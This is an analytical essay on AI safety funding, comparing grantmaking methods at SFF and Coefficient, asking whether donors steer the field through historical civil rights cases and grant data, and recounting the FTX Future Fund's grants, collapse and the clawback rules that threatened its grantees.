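Some critics object that few AI safety grantmakers have experience in mainstream philanthropy. SFF's Recommenders are mostly researchers, writers and people who run organisations. Liron Shapira, a Main Recommender in 2026, hosts a podcast about AI risk. People who have spent years at an established foundation might be better at handling conflicts of interest, turning applicants down, and working with organisations that can't risk offending a funder.

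Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that most philanthropists fail to give their money away well, that grifters and bureaucratic momentum cause huge inefficiencies, and that foundations rarely attract world-class evaluators. A donor's foundation may also end up pursuing aims the donor doesn't share. Parikh's preference for grantmakers who still do research or build organisations rests on a similar idea, that knowledge of the field matters more than knowledge of philanthropy. Habryka is selling an alternative to the conventional foundation, so he has an interest in thinking poorly of it, but someone who knows nothing about machine learning would struggle to assess a proposal about how language models work internally.

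SFF's difficulties in 2026 were mostly administrative. Its organisers misdescribed the role of an advisory panel, delayed decisions, and published a recommendation that they soon withdrew. Experienced administrators might have prevented much of this without any role in choosing grants. The criticism seems fair about how the process was run, but weaker as an argument for replacing the people who judge the research.

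It also applies less to Coefficient, which uses investigators, written cases, senior approvals and legal checks much as an ordinary foundation does. Lightcone Commons has at least one evaluator with a conventional background, Stuart Buck, who was vice-president of research at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation.

### Many evaluators and one fortune

The two methods tend to make different mistakes about applicants. Suppose an evaluator recognises a good but unusual project half the time, and falls for a bad one 5% of the time. If two evaluators must both approve, they will fund a quarter of the good projects and only one in 400 of the bad ones. If any one of twelve can fund a project, they will miss almost none of the good ones, but will fund 46% of the bad ones. (The calculation treats evaluators as independent, which they aren't. Coefficient's approvers read the investigator's write-up,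 and SFF's Recommenders talk to each other.)

A donor who thinks a few brilliant projects will produce most of the benefit should prefer the S-process and accept some waste. A donor who worries more about harmful grants has a reason to prefer Coefficient's approvals. Applicants benefit from having both, since a project that interests no one at Coefficient can still find a supporter at SFF.

Neither method does much to correct a mistake in the donor's own priorities. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, tells applicants that what SFF funds "all comes down to" Tallinn's philanthropic priorities, which put the risk of human extinction from AI first. Tallinn helps choose the Recommenders, decides how much to trust each of them, and has the final say on their grants. He can also make grants on his own, as he did to MIT in 2023. If he is wrong about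 which dangers matter most, the Recommenders can try to persuade him, but they can't give his money to causes he refuses to fund. Coefficient's staff are in the same position with Good Ventures.

Extra evaluators can't protect the field if a donor loses money. In 2025 SFF's Recommenders and Speculators were all directing Tallinn's wealth, so if it had halved, they would all have had less to give at the same time. Moskovitz's decision to join in 2026 brought no new fortune to the field, but it let some of his money reach projects that Coefficient's own staff might have turned down.

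SFF has also tried to bring in money from other donors. Of the $34.33 million it recommended in 2025, $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipient raised money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted this condition received a boost from the algorithm. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also listed grants that its Recommenders would have made with more money, so that other donors could fund them. An organisation that raises the required money gains supporters who might stay if Tallinn leaves. If those supporters give through Coefficient or Lightcone Commons, however, some of the matching money may still come from Moskovitz or Tallinn.

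## Whether donors steer the field

The people who choose grants on behalf of Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn can't fund causes those donors refuse to support. Over several years, that limit could change what AI safety researchers work on and how.

A donor may channel a movement's form and tactics, for example by drawing activists from street protest into litigation, or may capture its agenda. But donors and movements may also agree from the start, which can look much the same from outside. The US civil rights movement is a good case for studying the difference because its organisations and their funders left extensive records.

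### Foundations and the civil rights movement

In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert asked whether outside money had started the civil rights movement and whether it had later tamed it. McCarthy and Zald had partly credited external resources for Black mobilisation. Jenkins and Eckert compared newspaper reports of protests with funding figures to see which came first. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university course slides, they found that people mobilised before the outside money arrived. Funding then declined after 1973, once disruptive protest had subsided.

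The money affected which civil rights organisations prospered. Funders favoured moderate groups, especially after the mid-1960s, and Jenkins and Eckert concluded that this steered the movement's organisations in a moderate direction. Funders could do this without changing any activist's mind, because their grants let moderate groups hire more staff. Paid professionals tend to introduce formal procedures and prefer conventional tactics, as Suzanne Staggenborg found in abortion rights groups. But Jenkins and Eckert also found grants to known militants that looked like sincere support, and little sign that funding distracted the movement from Black power's more radical agenda.

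Militants may have helped moderates raise money. Herbert Haines found that funding for moderate Black organisations rose between 1950 and 1970, and he thought radicals had made funders more willing to support the moderates.

Jenkins and Halcli later studied social movement philanthropy from 1953 to 1990. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes their conclusion that foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism", but gives an exception. In 1953, before the movement's best-known protests, two foundations began paying for voter education projects in the South through the Highlander Center, a training school for activists. Funders' preferences are clearer in the late 1960s, when the Ford Foundation favoured established organisations working in education and law, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

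AI safety had no mass protests for donors to follow. Campos and Schiff think it most resembles other movements led by elites, such as the open-source internet community and the nuclear safety community. But small groups of researchers existed before the large donors arrived, so donors could still have followed other people's ideas. The company that runs SFF's grant process does channel the movement mildly, by refusing to pay for work that it expects to inflame public debate about AI. This favours research institutes over angry campaigners. Many researchers would approve of that rule, but it still affects the movement's tactics.

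### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis makes the stronger claim that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, captured the agenda of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading civil rights organisation of its time. The NAACP had fought mainly against lynching and mob violence. After 1930 it turned to the campaign against segregated schools that led to the Supreme Court's decision in Brown v. Board of Education in 1954.

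Francis read the minutes of roughly 320 NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted references to racial violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence was mentioned most often every year until 1931, when mentions of education began to rise sharply. She used letters and reports from both organisations to find out why.

The Garland Fund at first supported the NAACP's own priorities. In 1922 it gave $2,500 towards the campaign for a federal law against lynching. Charles Garland, whose inheritance paid for the fund, had told its directors not to control the policies of the groups they supported. But in 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and began to design projects themselves.

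James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the fund's board, advised the directors in 1924 to put the campaign against lynching first. A 1929 plan instead allotted that campaign $10,000 of roughly $300,000, the smallest item in the budget. By May 1930 the fund's committee had cut the plan to $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing, and had dropped racial violence from its aims. The board approved the plan by six votes to five.

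Walter White had to draft the proposal for the NAACP, and his letters show little enthusiasm. He was slow to send estimates, and eventually asked Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, exactly what Ernst wanted. When White sent the draft, he told Ernst he had "no pride of authorship".

Francis attributes the change to the NAACP's lack of alternatives. Before the Garland Fund, the NAACP had never received foundation money or a gift of $1,000 or more. The fund offered its largest donation ever and tied the money to a different goal. Francis expects capture to be most likely when an organisation is young or in financial trouble and has few other funders.

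The political scientist Steven Teles has a different model, "organizational maintenance", in which groups adapt to donors to survive. Francis accepts this as part of the explanation, but thinks it hides how little choice Black leaders had when white people controlled most of the wealth. White's letters support her account of his reluctance.

They explain less about the final step. The Great Depression cut the fund's assets, and its directors approved only $10,000 at first. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, decided that this was too little for national campaigns on both schools and transport, and concentrated on schools. Counting topics in the minutes is also a weak measure, because a board with a grant for school lawsuits will naturally discuss schools more. And the NAACP kept lobbying for a federal anti-lynching law in the 1930s, so the fund changed the NAACP's priorities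 without making it abandon the old ones.

Other cases show how much donors' terms can vary. Kohl-Arenas and Francis, in *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle*, describe how foundations helped Cesar Chavez's farmworker movement set up a service organisation in the late 1960s. After years of negotiation, Chavez accepted terms that ruled out economic pressure on growers, and the movement shifted from organising workers towards providing services. The Ford Foundation had less to change at the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, because both organisations already believed in a moderate form of Black power based on leadership training and individual advancement.

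Some donors leave more decisions to others. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The ‘Warping Effects’ of Philanthropy* (2020) gives the example of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which spent nearly $700 million to prevent tobacco use between 1991 and 2009, much of it through coalitions in 40 states. The software entrepreneur Tim Gill gave over $400 million to campaigns for gay rights and gay marriage, and state groups controlled much of the work. SFF's evaluators have some of the same freedom, although Tallinn helps to choose them.

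### Selection and the rise of evaluations

AI safety donors influence research most directly by choosing which projects to fund. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a LessWrong post, sorted Open Philanthropy's technical grants by subject. It found $28 million in grants for 2024, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. The remaining $9 million or so went to all other subjects, including interpretability (the study of how models work internally), robustness and forecasting.

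The percentage is less exact than it looks. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* classified most grants from their names alone, and its author says that there are definitely errors. The total may also be too low, because Open Philanthropy itself put its technical giving for the year at about $50 million. If none of the missing $22 million went to evaluations, their share was 38%. If all of it did, their share was 82%. (Coefficient's figure of $168 million for 2024 also covers security and fieldbuilding.)

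Open Philanthropy had asked for much of this work. It published a request for proposals to test how well language model agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, perform "consequential real-world tasks". One grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. defun (2024) objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two grants went to professors who were also developing agents, and so were making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,052,500 to the Algorithmic Research Group for evaluations of language models.

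Open Philanthropy acted a little like the Garland Fund after 1929 by naming the subject before anyone applied. But it did not ask a struggling organisation to give up its main cause, and researchers who already wanted to build benchmarks could apply without changing their plans.

Donors can still change a field even if no group changes its plans. Suppose that ten groups of equal size work on AI safety, five on evaluations and five on theory. A donor pays the evaluation groups to double in size and gives the theorists nothing. Two-thirds of the field's researchers then work on evaluations, up from half, though every group is doing the work it always wanted to do. Kohl-Arenas and Francis describe a similar effect in recent criminal justice philanthropy, where large foundations mostly funded groups that wanted to reform the police and prisons. This gave those groups an advantage over abolitionists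 without changing any abolitionist group's agenda.

Open Philanthropy clearly chose to fund evaluations in 2024, but it's less clear that the field would have neglected them otherwise. Researchers had founded ARC Evals, now METR, in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, and public agencies soon wanted tests too. The July 2026 dataset of AI safety events lists about $97 million in grants for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Public bodies in Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States account for $76 million of that, though some of those entries are multi-year budgets for whole institutes.

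The dataset lists $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations. Replacing that with the $19 million from the LessWrong post would raise Open Philanthropy's share of the total from under 2% to only about 17%. Governments therefore had their own reasons to pay for evaluations, probably the need to know what the new models could do. But they weren't entirely independent of the donors, since some of their staff, such as Paul Christiano, came from donor-funded non-profits.

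Another complaint in the LessWrong post is that very few grants aimed directly at making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe to build. A benchmark can show that a model is dangerous without making it safer, but a company or regulator that wants to stop a dangerous release needs some way to recognise it. The 2025 open call covered technical safety research more generally and might have produced a different mix of grants. Grants from one year, especially a year with a large call for benchmarks, are a poor guide to what a donor wants over a decade.

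### Guessing what donors want

Researchers may also adapt to donors before they apply. A laboratory head who prefers theory might propose work on evaluations instead, expecting that proposal to succeed. The donor would then see only applications for work it already liked, and they would all look sincere.

Coefficient's staff find most grantees themselves, and it no longer publishes detailed explanations of its grants, so a researcher who wants its money has to infer its preferences from the grants list and from conversations. People who know the staff can guess these preferences better, but they may also find it harder to tell whether an argument changed their minds because it was good or because a funder made it.

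There is very little direct evidence of how often this happens. AI safety has no published equivalent of White's correspondence with Ernst, and people who depend on a donor have good reason not to complain in public. Someone who shifts from theory to evaluations might be hoping for a grant, or might think powerful AI will arrive too soon for theory to help.

General support gives grantees less need to anticipate what donors want. Redwood could develop AI control without first describing it in a project proposal. Its leaders still needed a renewal eventually, and they may have cared what Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy leader on their board, thought of the work. But they had more room to disagree than they would have had with a project grant.

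### When donors withdraw

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas, the clearest case of the donors themselves narrowing what their advisers could fund. Those areas made up less than 5% of its grantmaking, but a small field can depend on such a share for most of its income.

The foundation's advisers at Open Philanthropy had considered at least some of this work worth funding, so the withdrawal is hard to explain as agreement between the foundation and its advisers. Moskovitz said in the discussion that followed that grants take up attention and put reputation at risk, as well as costing money. Those are understandable concerns for a donor, but they are not judgements of the research.

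Oliver Habryka has said that the areas that lost funding included work on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) and the rationality community around LessWrong. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, lost access to Good Ventures' money and appealed to the public for donations at the end of 2024. Lightcone survived, and by 2026 Moskovitz was planning to give money through its new platform, Lightcone Commons. A withdrawal can therefore be partial or temporary, but it can still do lasting damage if researchers leave before the money returns or if people in neighbouring areas fear losing their funding too.

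Donors can make their withdrawal less abrupt by giving a final grant, which gives an organisation time to find other funders, if any exist. When Open Philanthropy stopped supporting Crate Free USA, which campaigns against confining pigs in crates, it made a final "exit grant" of $69,900 over two years.

Open Philanthropy also reduced its funding for parts of technical safety without announcing that it was leaving them. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that grants for everything except evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022. If $9 million remained in 2024, the earlier figure was about $45 million. The real fall was smaller if the 2024 total is missing some grants. A change in priorities, a higher bar for grants, or too few staff to investigate them could explain the fall. Whatever the cause, researchers in those areas had less money to compete for.

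### The charge of a near-monoculture

Some academics think the field's uniformity is a more serious problem than any particular grant. In a 2023 editorial in Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, called AI safety a "near-monoculture". They wanted people from more disciplines, including those who study how AI affects society, to help decide what makes it safe.

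Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors examined how such a culture might sustain itself. They treat effective altruists, people concerned with existential risk and AI safety researchers as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed how its members develop and spread ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a university group, read about extinction risk on a forum, get career advice and then write papers for the forum's readers, and at each step would meet people who already agree about what matters.

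Donors matter in this account because they pay for much of the career advice, prizes and research. Ahmed and her co-authors say that FTX's grants in 2022 strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI. They also observe that the community's members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas can spread even if a donor disappears.

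Their method is better suited to describing how ideas circulate than to showing who changed whose mind. They deliberately leave out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so their analysis can't show whether AI safety is more uniform than a typical academic field. Physicists and economists also train their students in a shared way of thinking.

The timing suggests that donors did not create the field's culture. Campos and Schiff link the charge of monoculture to the rationalists, whose ways of thinking developed around MIRI and LessWrong from the late 2000s. Early researchers at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, most of whom had no technical background in AI, established terms such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015, after many of these ideas were in place.

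Donors who share a culture can keep that culture dominant in the field, because their grantmakers rely partly on overlapping networks. Outsiders with a different idea of AI safety may find that nobody in these networks knows their work. Schmidt Sciences and the NSF programme brought in some researchers from other backgrounds, which probably added more intellectual variety than another funder using the same contacts would have.

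### Influence over AI policy

Researchers who dislike a donor's priorities can look for another funder, but voters have no comparable choice when private money affects which experts advise the government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said this network turned officials' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also feared that rules such as licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Some of the donors own shares in such companies, which strengthens that suspicion.

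Open Philanthropy and Horizon disputed this account and said that Horizon operates independently. That December, Politico also reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress. Privately funded advisers are common in Washington, where congressional offices have small budgets and few technical experts. That makes Open Philanthropy's conduct less unusual, though opponents of private money in policymaking could object to both programmes.

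The donors have spent more on policy, and grants for AI governance in the July 2026 dataset rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But access to policymakers has not reliably led to legislation. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that many AI safety groups supported, and the following January President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. California did pass a milder transparency law in 2025.

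These defeats show that the donors can't buy whatever policy they like, but their money may still influence policy by getting officials to discuss a subject at all. Campos and Schiff note that AI has drawn less public attention than climate change or animal welfare. When officials ask whom it represents, an institute that depends on one couple's foundation has a harder time answering than a movement that could point to many paying members.

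### Money and research attention

If donors controlled the research agenda, one might expect papers on a subject to increase after the grants did. The compiler of the July 2026 dataset compared the two and found that they rarely move together. For each subject, the compiler took the number of preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) and divided it by the number one would expect from its funding:

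G = log₂(p / (r × m))

Here p is the number of preprints on the subject, m is the money it received in itemised grants, and r is the average number of preprints per dollar across the field. A value of zero means the subject has the average ratio of preprints to money, and each additional point doubles that ratio.

Interpretability has about 37 times as many preprints as its grants would predict, which makes G about 5.2, whereas governance has fewer than its funding would predict. Interpretability preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, with only $1.04 million in itemised grants. Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback grew even faster, from 25 to 1,777 over the same period, although the dataset has no itemised grants for it. AI companies had made the method a standard part of their products, and researchers had plenty of reasons to study it without donor funding.

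The figure for interpretability is probably much too high. The dataset of 79 grants omits most of Coefficient's giving and the salaries of people who study interpretability at companies such as Anthropic, and its compiler could not assign every grant to a subject. If interpretability had received $10.4 million, its ratio would be about 3.7 instead of 37. The count of papers is also imperfect, because it depends on search terms, and policy researchers often publish reports that such a search would miss.

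Even perfect figures on grants and papers would not settle whether donors led researchers or followed them. Grants to Redwood came before most of the papers on AI control, but they were for general support, and Redwood's staff developed the idea themselves. Papers can also come before grants even when a donor prompted them, because researchers may start writing about a subject once a donor announces that it will fund it the following year.

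The field's growth is better evidence against strong donor control. A separate tally, which counts each safety preprint once, rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, nearly elevenfold. Coefficient's giving grew about fourfold in that time, even when the later figure includes security and fieldbuilding. Unless its grantees became far more productive, many of the new papers must have come from people with other sources of income. Donors' preferences matter most at the non-profits that depend on their grants, and much less at companies and in university departments.

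### Telling steering from agreement

A large share of grants for one subject is weak evidence of steering, because it would also appear if donors and researchers agreed. Suppose it appears in 80% of fields where donors steer and in 60% of fields where they don't. Someone who started at even odds should raise their estimate that donors steer the field only to 57%. Letters like White's might turn up in 30% of steered fields but in only 3% of others, so finding them would justify an estimate of 91%. (These percentages are invented.)

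Besides letters, researchers could compare what the same organisations do with project grants and with general support. If a laboratory works on evaluations when a donor specifies them but returns to theory when it can choose freely, the donor is probably steering it. If it still chooses evaluations with general support, it more likely agrees with the donor, although it may still be thinking about its next grant renewal.

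Rejected applications could help show whether grants change what people work on, which a list of grants alone cannot. A funder could let outside researchers follow applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups had similar plans but only the winners were working on the funder's preferred subject three years later, the money would have made a difference, at least to what people could afford to do. Grantmaking.ai turned down more than 500 applications for its first $1 million, so it would have enough cases for a rough comparison if it kept its evaluators' scores.

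There is good evidence of selection, since Open Philanthropy published a request for benchmarks and then paid for many of them. Good Ventures' withdrawal shows that a donor can also remove subjects from its advisers' list for reasons other than the quality of the work. Nobody has shown that an established AI safety organisation changed its main cause against its leaders' wishes to please a donor, as Francis argues the NAACP did. Such capture would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring.

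Sudden losses of funding offer another test of donors' influence. If researchers keep working on a subject after its donor leaves, they probably believed in it. Good Ventures' withdrawal is an imperfect example because the foundation chose which areas to leave, and other donors may have shared its doubts. A donor's bankruptcy would be more informative because it cuts off funding for reasons unrelated to the research.

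## The FTX Future Fund: its grants, its collapse and the claims on its grantees

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund at the end of February 2022. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its interests included AI safety, pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) said the team planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could give as much as $1 billion. Even the lower figure was more than Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in 2021, although the Future Fund would divide its money among many causes.

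Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive. The other founding members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher William MacAskill, who had helped to start effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined by June, bringing the team to five. For the team to give away $1 billion in a year, each member would have had to average $200 million, nearly nine times what Coefficient's AI grantmakers need to average in 2026.

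Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. At 20 he had decided to "earn to give", meaning to pursue a well-paid career in order to donate the income. The foundation's other large donors were Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all senior figures at FTX or at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The wealth of all four depended on one business and would disappear if it failed.

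That business had been using its customers' deposits to cover Alameda's losses. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Ellison, Wang and Singh had already pleaded guilty, and all three testified against him. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, as FTF News reported.

### The open call and the regrantors

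The team wanted to test ways of giving money away quickly. It began with an open call, which gave applicants three weeks to propose projects. More than 1,700 applied and the fund accepted 69, or 4%. The team had hoped to attract technology founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the promising applications came from people already in effective altruism or working on the fund's causes.

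The team was more pleased with regranting. It tried this with 20 people in February and expanded it in April to more than 100, each with a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars. They could recommend a grant to anyone. The fund's staff checked mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. A second group could recommend grants but had no budgets. The team assigned people to the two groups partly at random so that it could compare the groups.

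The fund also paid its regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had found. Regrantors therefore had a reason to look for unknown people early, but also to favour projects that the staff would like.

By mid-June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The staff's share of the AI grants below is the total minus the other two groups' shares. The dollar figures don't add up exactly because the fund rounded them.

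| Who found the project | All grants | Value ($m) | AI grants | Value ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regrantors | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Fund staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | about 4 |
| **Total** | **262** | **132** | **76** | **20** |

AI received only 15% of the money, less than biological risks or effective altruism. Regrantors found most of the AI projects, many of them for students and people changing career. But a single regrant of $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant based on a language model, was probably almost half of what regrantors gave to AI.

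Grant sizes varied widely across the whole fund. The 119 smallest grants, each under $50,000, totalled about $2 million, while 41 grants of at least $500,000 totalled $109 million. FTX money therefore reached many individuals in small amounts but was concentrated in a few organisations.

More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, although some had spent their whole budgets and been given more. The staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor's judgement. That result is encouraging but not independent, because the same staff had approved the grants a few weeks earlier. They planned to review the programme more systematically when the trial ended in the autumn, a few weeks before FTX collapsed.

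### November 2022

Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX in early November, after a leaked balance sheet raised doubts about Alameda. FTX could not pay them all. On 10 November the Future Fund's five staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned. In their resignation letter they wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its commitments.

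FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, 11 November. Some accounts also date the team's resignation to the 11th, but *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022), published that day by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, dates it to the 10th. Time zones probably explain the difference.

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The fund had awarded him $158,000, enough for about three of the four years he expected to need, but had not paid it. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money. He couldn't, so he asked the university to hold his place and left on 1 February. Howcroft (2023) reported his case for Reuters in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*. By Reuters' count, the fund had announced more than $13 million for university-linked projects, including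 grants of over $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at leading universities.

Kettnaker could have avoided the problem only by waiting for the money to arrive before enrolling, which few students would think to do when a large foundation has promised to pay. The grant was also his only funding, whereas an established professor who lost the same amount might have had to cancel a project but would still have had a salary.

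A few organisations had been more suspicious. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and the statistics website Our World in Data had both backed away from FTX money months earlier. Both cited red flags but would not tell Financial Advisor what these were for its article *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*.

People within effective altruism had heard complaints as well. A group of early employees left Alameda in 2018 after a dispute with Bankman-Fried. In the discussion under the Future Fund team's resignation letter, one of these former employees recalled Bankman-Fried's disregard for legal safeguards and said the fraud was entirely in character. Another former employee thought some accounts of the dispute were exaggerated. Neither claimed that the team had known customers' money was missing.

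The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that hardly anyone connected with the fund had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself, so he doubted their ability to predict such risks in larger and more distant systems. The comparison is a little unfair, because detecting the fraud required access to records that FTX was hiding, and professional investors missed it too. But the staff could have seen that the fund might run out of money without suspecting a crime, because they knew that all its main donors had made their fortunes in the same young and volatile industry.

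### Promised and paid

Published totals for the Future Fund range from about $100 million to $160 million, mostly because they count different things. The $132 million covers grants and investments by mid-June 2022. The fund expected to add about $25 million soon afterwards, which would bring the total to about $157 million, close to the $160 million often quoted for its commitments by that autumn. The lowest figure, around $100 million, comes from the EA Forum's *Future Fund* wiki entry, which cites an archived copy of the fund's website. That website was an imperfect record, since a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, was listed there at the end of August and later disappeared without explanation.

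None of these figures is the amount that reached grantees. Reuters describes the $132 million as money spent, but the fund counted grants when it committed to them and could pay them later or in instalments. A person familiar with the matter told Financial Advisor that about $90 million of the promised money would never be paid. If that is right and the fund had committed $160 million, it had paid about $70 million, or 44%. The estimate depends on one anonymous source, but it is plausible because the fund had made most of its commitments in the previous nine months.

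Bankman-Fried's other foundations normally paid in instalments too. Fortune (2022) reported that one of them, Building a Stronger Future, had paid the news organisation ProPublica the first part of a $5 million grant before FTX collapsed, and then put the payments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold. A recipient that had hired staff for all three years had to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

Estimates for AI safety alone vary even more. One count of named grants comes to $18.7 million, slightly less than the $20 million the fund had listed under AI by June. A broader estimate is about $32 million. The later grants could account for most of the gap. Adding the $6.6 million reported for Redwood Research in July and the $6.5 million the Center for AI Safety received between May and September would raise the June figure to about $33 million. But some of the centre's money may already be in the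 June count, and the fund classed some related work, such as forecasting, under other headings.

All these totals exclude the $500 million that FTX invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic's founders wanted to make AI safer, but FTX received shares and could expect to profit if the company succeeded. Including the investment would make FTX look like by far the largest AI safety donor of the year, although its grants to the field were at most about a fifteenth of the amount it invested in Anthropic.

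### How a clawback works

A bankrupt company's remaining property goes into an estate, which its new managers run for the benefit of creditors. FTX owed most of its debts to customers. American law also lets an estate reverse some payments the company made before the bankruptcy. Lawyers call this a clawback, and there are two main grounds for one.

An estate can recover a "preferential" payment that the company made in the 90 days before filing for bankruptcy. The payment must have covered a debt the company already owed, and it must have given the recipient more than it would have received by waiting with the other creditors. The company must also have been insolvent at the time, which the law presumes for those 90 days. The rule applies even if nobody acted dishonestly. It stops a failing company from paying its favourite creditors in full while the rest get very little.

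According to the *Order Confirming the Second Amended Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* from the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, all but one of the FTX companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so for them the 90 days began on 13 August. Court documents list a payment on 20 September, 52 days before the filing and within the limit, to the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that was the legal home of Lightcone Infrastructure. The charity received another payment on 13 July, but that was 121 days before the filing and too early for this rule.

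The September payment still wasn't automatically recoverable. If FTX had signed a binding agreement to pay the grant in instalments, it owed the money, and the estate could argue that FTX had favoured the grantee over other creditors. That argument required an earlier debt, so if the payment was a gift, the estate would need a fraudulent-transfer claim instead.

This is a claim for a "fraudulent transfer", and it can cover payments made up to two years before the filing. For FTX, that period began on 11 November 2020, long before the Future Fund existed, so the estate could potentially reclaim every grant. The term is misleading, since the recipient need not have done anything wrong. An estate can make the claim by showing either that the company intended to hinder or defraud its creditors or that, whatever its intent, it was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value"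 in return.

Grants are very vulnerable to the second argument, because the legal test is what the company received, and a charity usually gives its donor nothing in return, even when it uses the grant exactly as promised. Suppose that an insolvent company pays $100,000 for a delivery van and another $100,000 for research on AI safety. The estate can sell the van to pay the creditors. It can't pay them with the research, even if the research is worth far more to humanity.

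FTX's largest payment to an organisation concerned with AI safety bought shares in Anthropic. The estate owned those shares, so FTX's new managers had no need to reverse the deal. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that they asked the court for permission to sell at "the most optimal and appropriate time". In March 2024 they sold most of the stake for more than $880 million, making a profit for FTX's creditors. Much smaller organisations that had received gifts from FTX were left with legal bills.

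A recipient who gave value in good faith can keep the money up to the amount of that value. This probably protected most people whom grantees had paid with FTX money, such as employees and landlords, since they had provided work or office space in exchange. It helped the grantees themselves much less. They could try to argue that FTX had bought a better reputation, but that reputation was worth nothing to the creditors by November 2022 and may even have helped FTX attract more deposits.

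How a grant was paid also affected how easily the estate could pursue it. The Future Fund could pay through its own non-profit, through FTX companies, or through charitable accounts belonging to its board members. The non-profit was not among the bankrupt companies, which complicated claims on the grants it had paid, though an estate can sometimes follow money from the first recipient to the next. Grants paid directly by a bankrupt company were easier to pursue, and Financial Advisor's source said that millions of dollars had come from one such company. Universities had noticed the confusing structure at the start, when several grants offices asked which organisation would be paying them and whether it was a registered charity.

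Others, like Kettnaker, had been promised money but had not received it. If their agreements were binding, they could file claims against the estate as creditors. But they would compete with FTX's customers for what was left, and even if a claim succeeded, the money would arrive too late to pay a term's fees.

### Organisations that returned the money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. Soon after the collapse, it promised to return the full amount without waiting for a court to decide whether it had to. ARC argued in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It also admitted that the choice was unusually easy for it, because it had spent little of the money and other donors were happy to replace it. In 2024 it paid the grant to FTX's estate, less its legal and administrative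 expenses.

ARC had said it might reconsider if the creditors unexpectedly recovered everything. By one measure they did, since in October 2024 a judge approved a plan under which 98% of creditors would receive about 119% of their claims. The plan put customers ahead of government regulators (Claims Journal, *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK*, 2024). But the estate valued each claim at the prices of 11 November 2022. Bitcoin was worth about $17,000 then and $96,000 by February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A customer who had held one bitcoin would get a little over $20,000, about a fifth of its February 2025 price.

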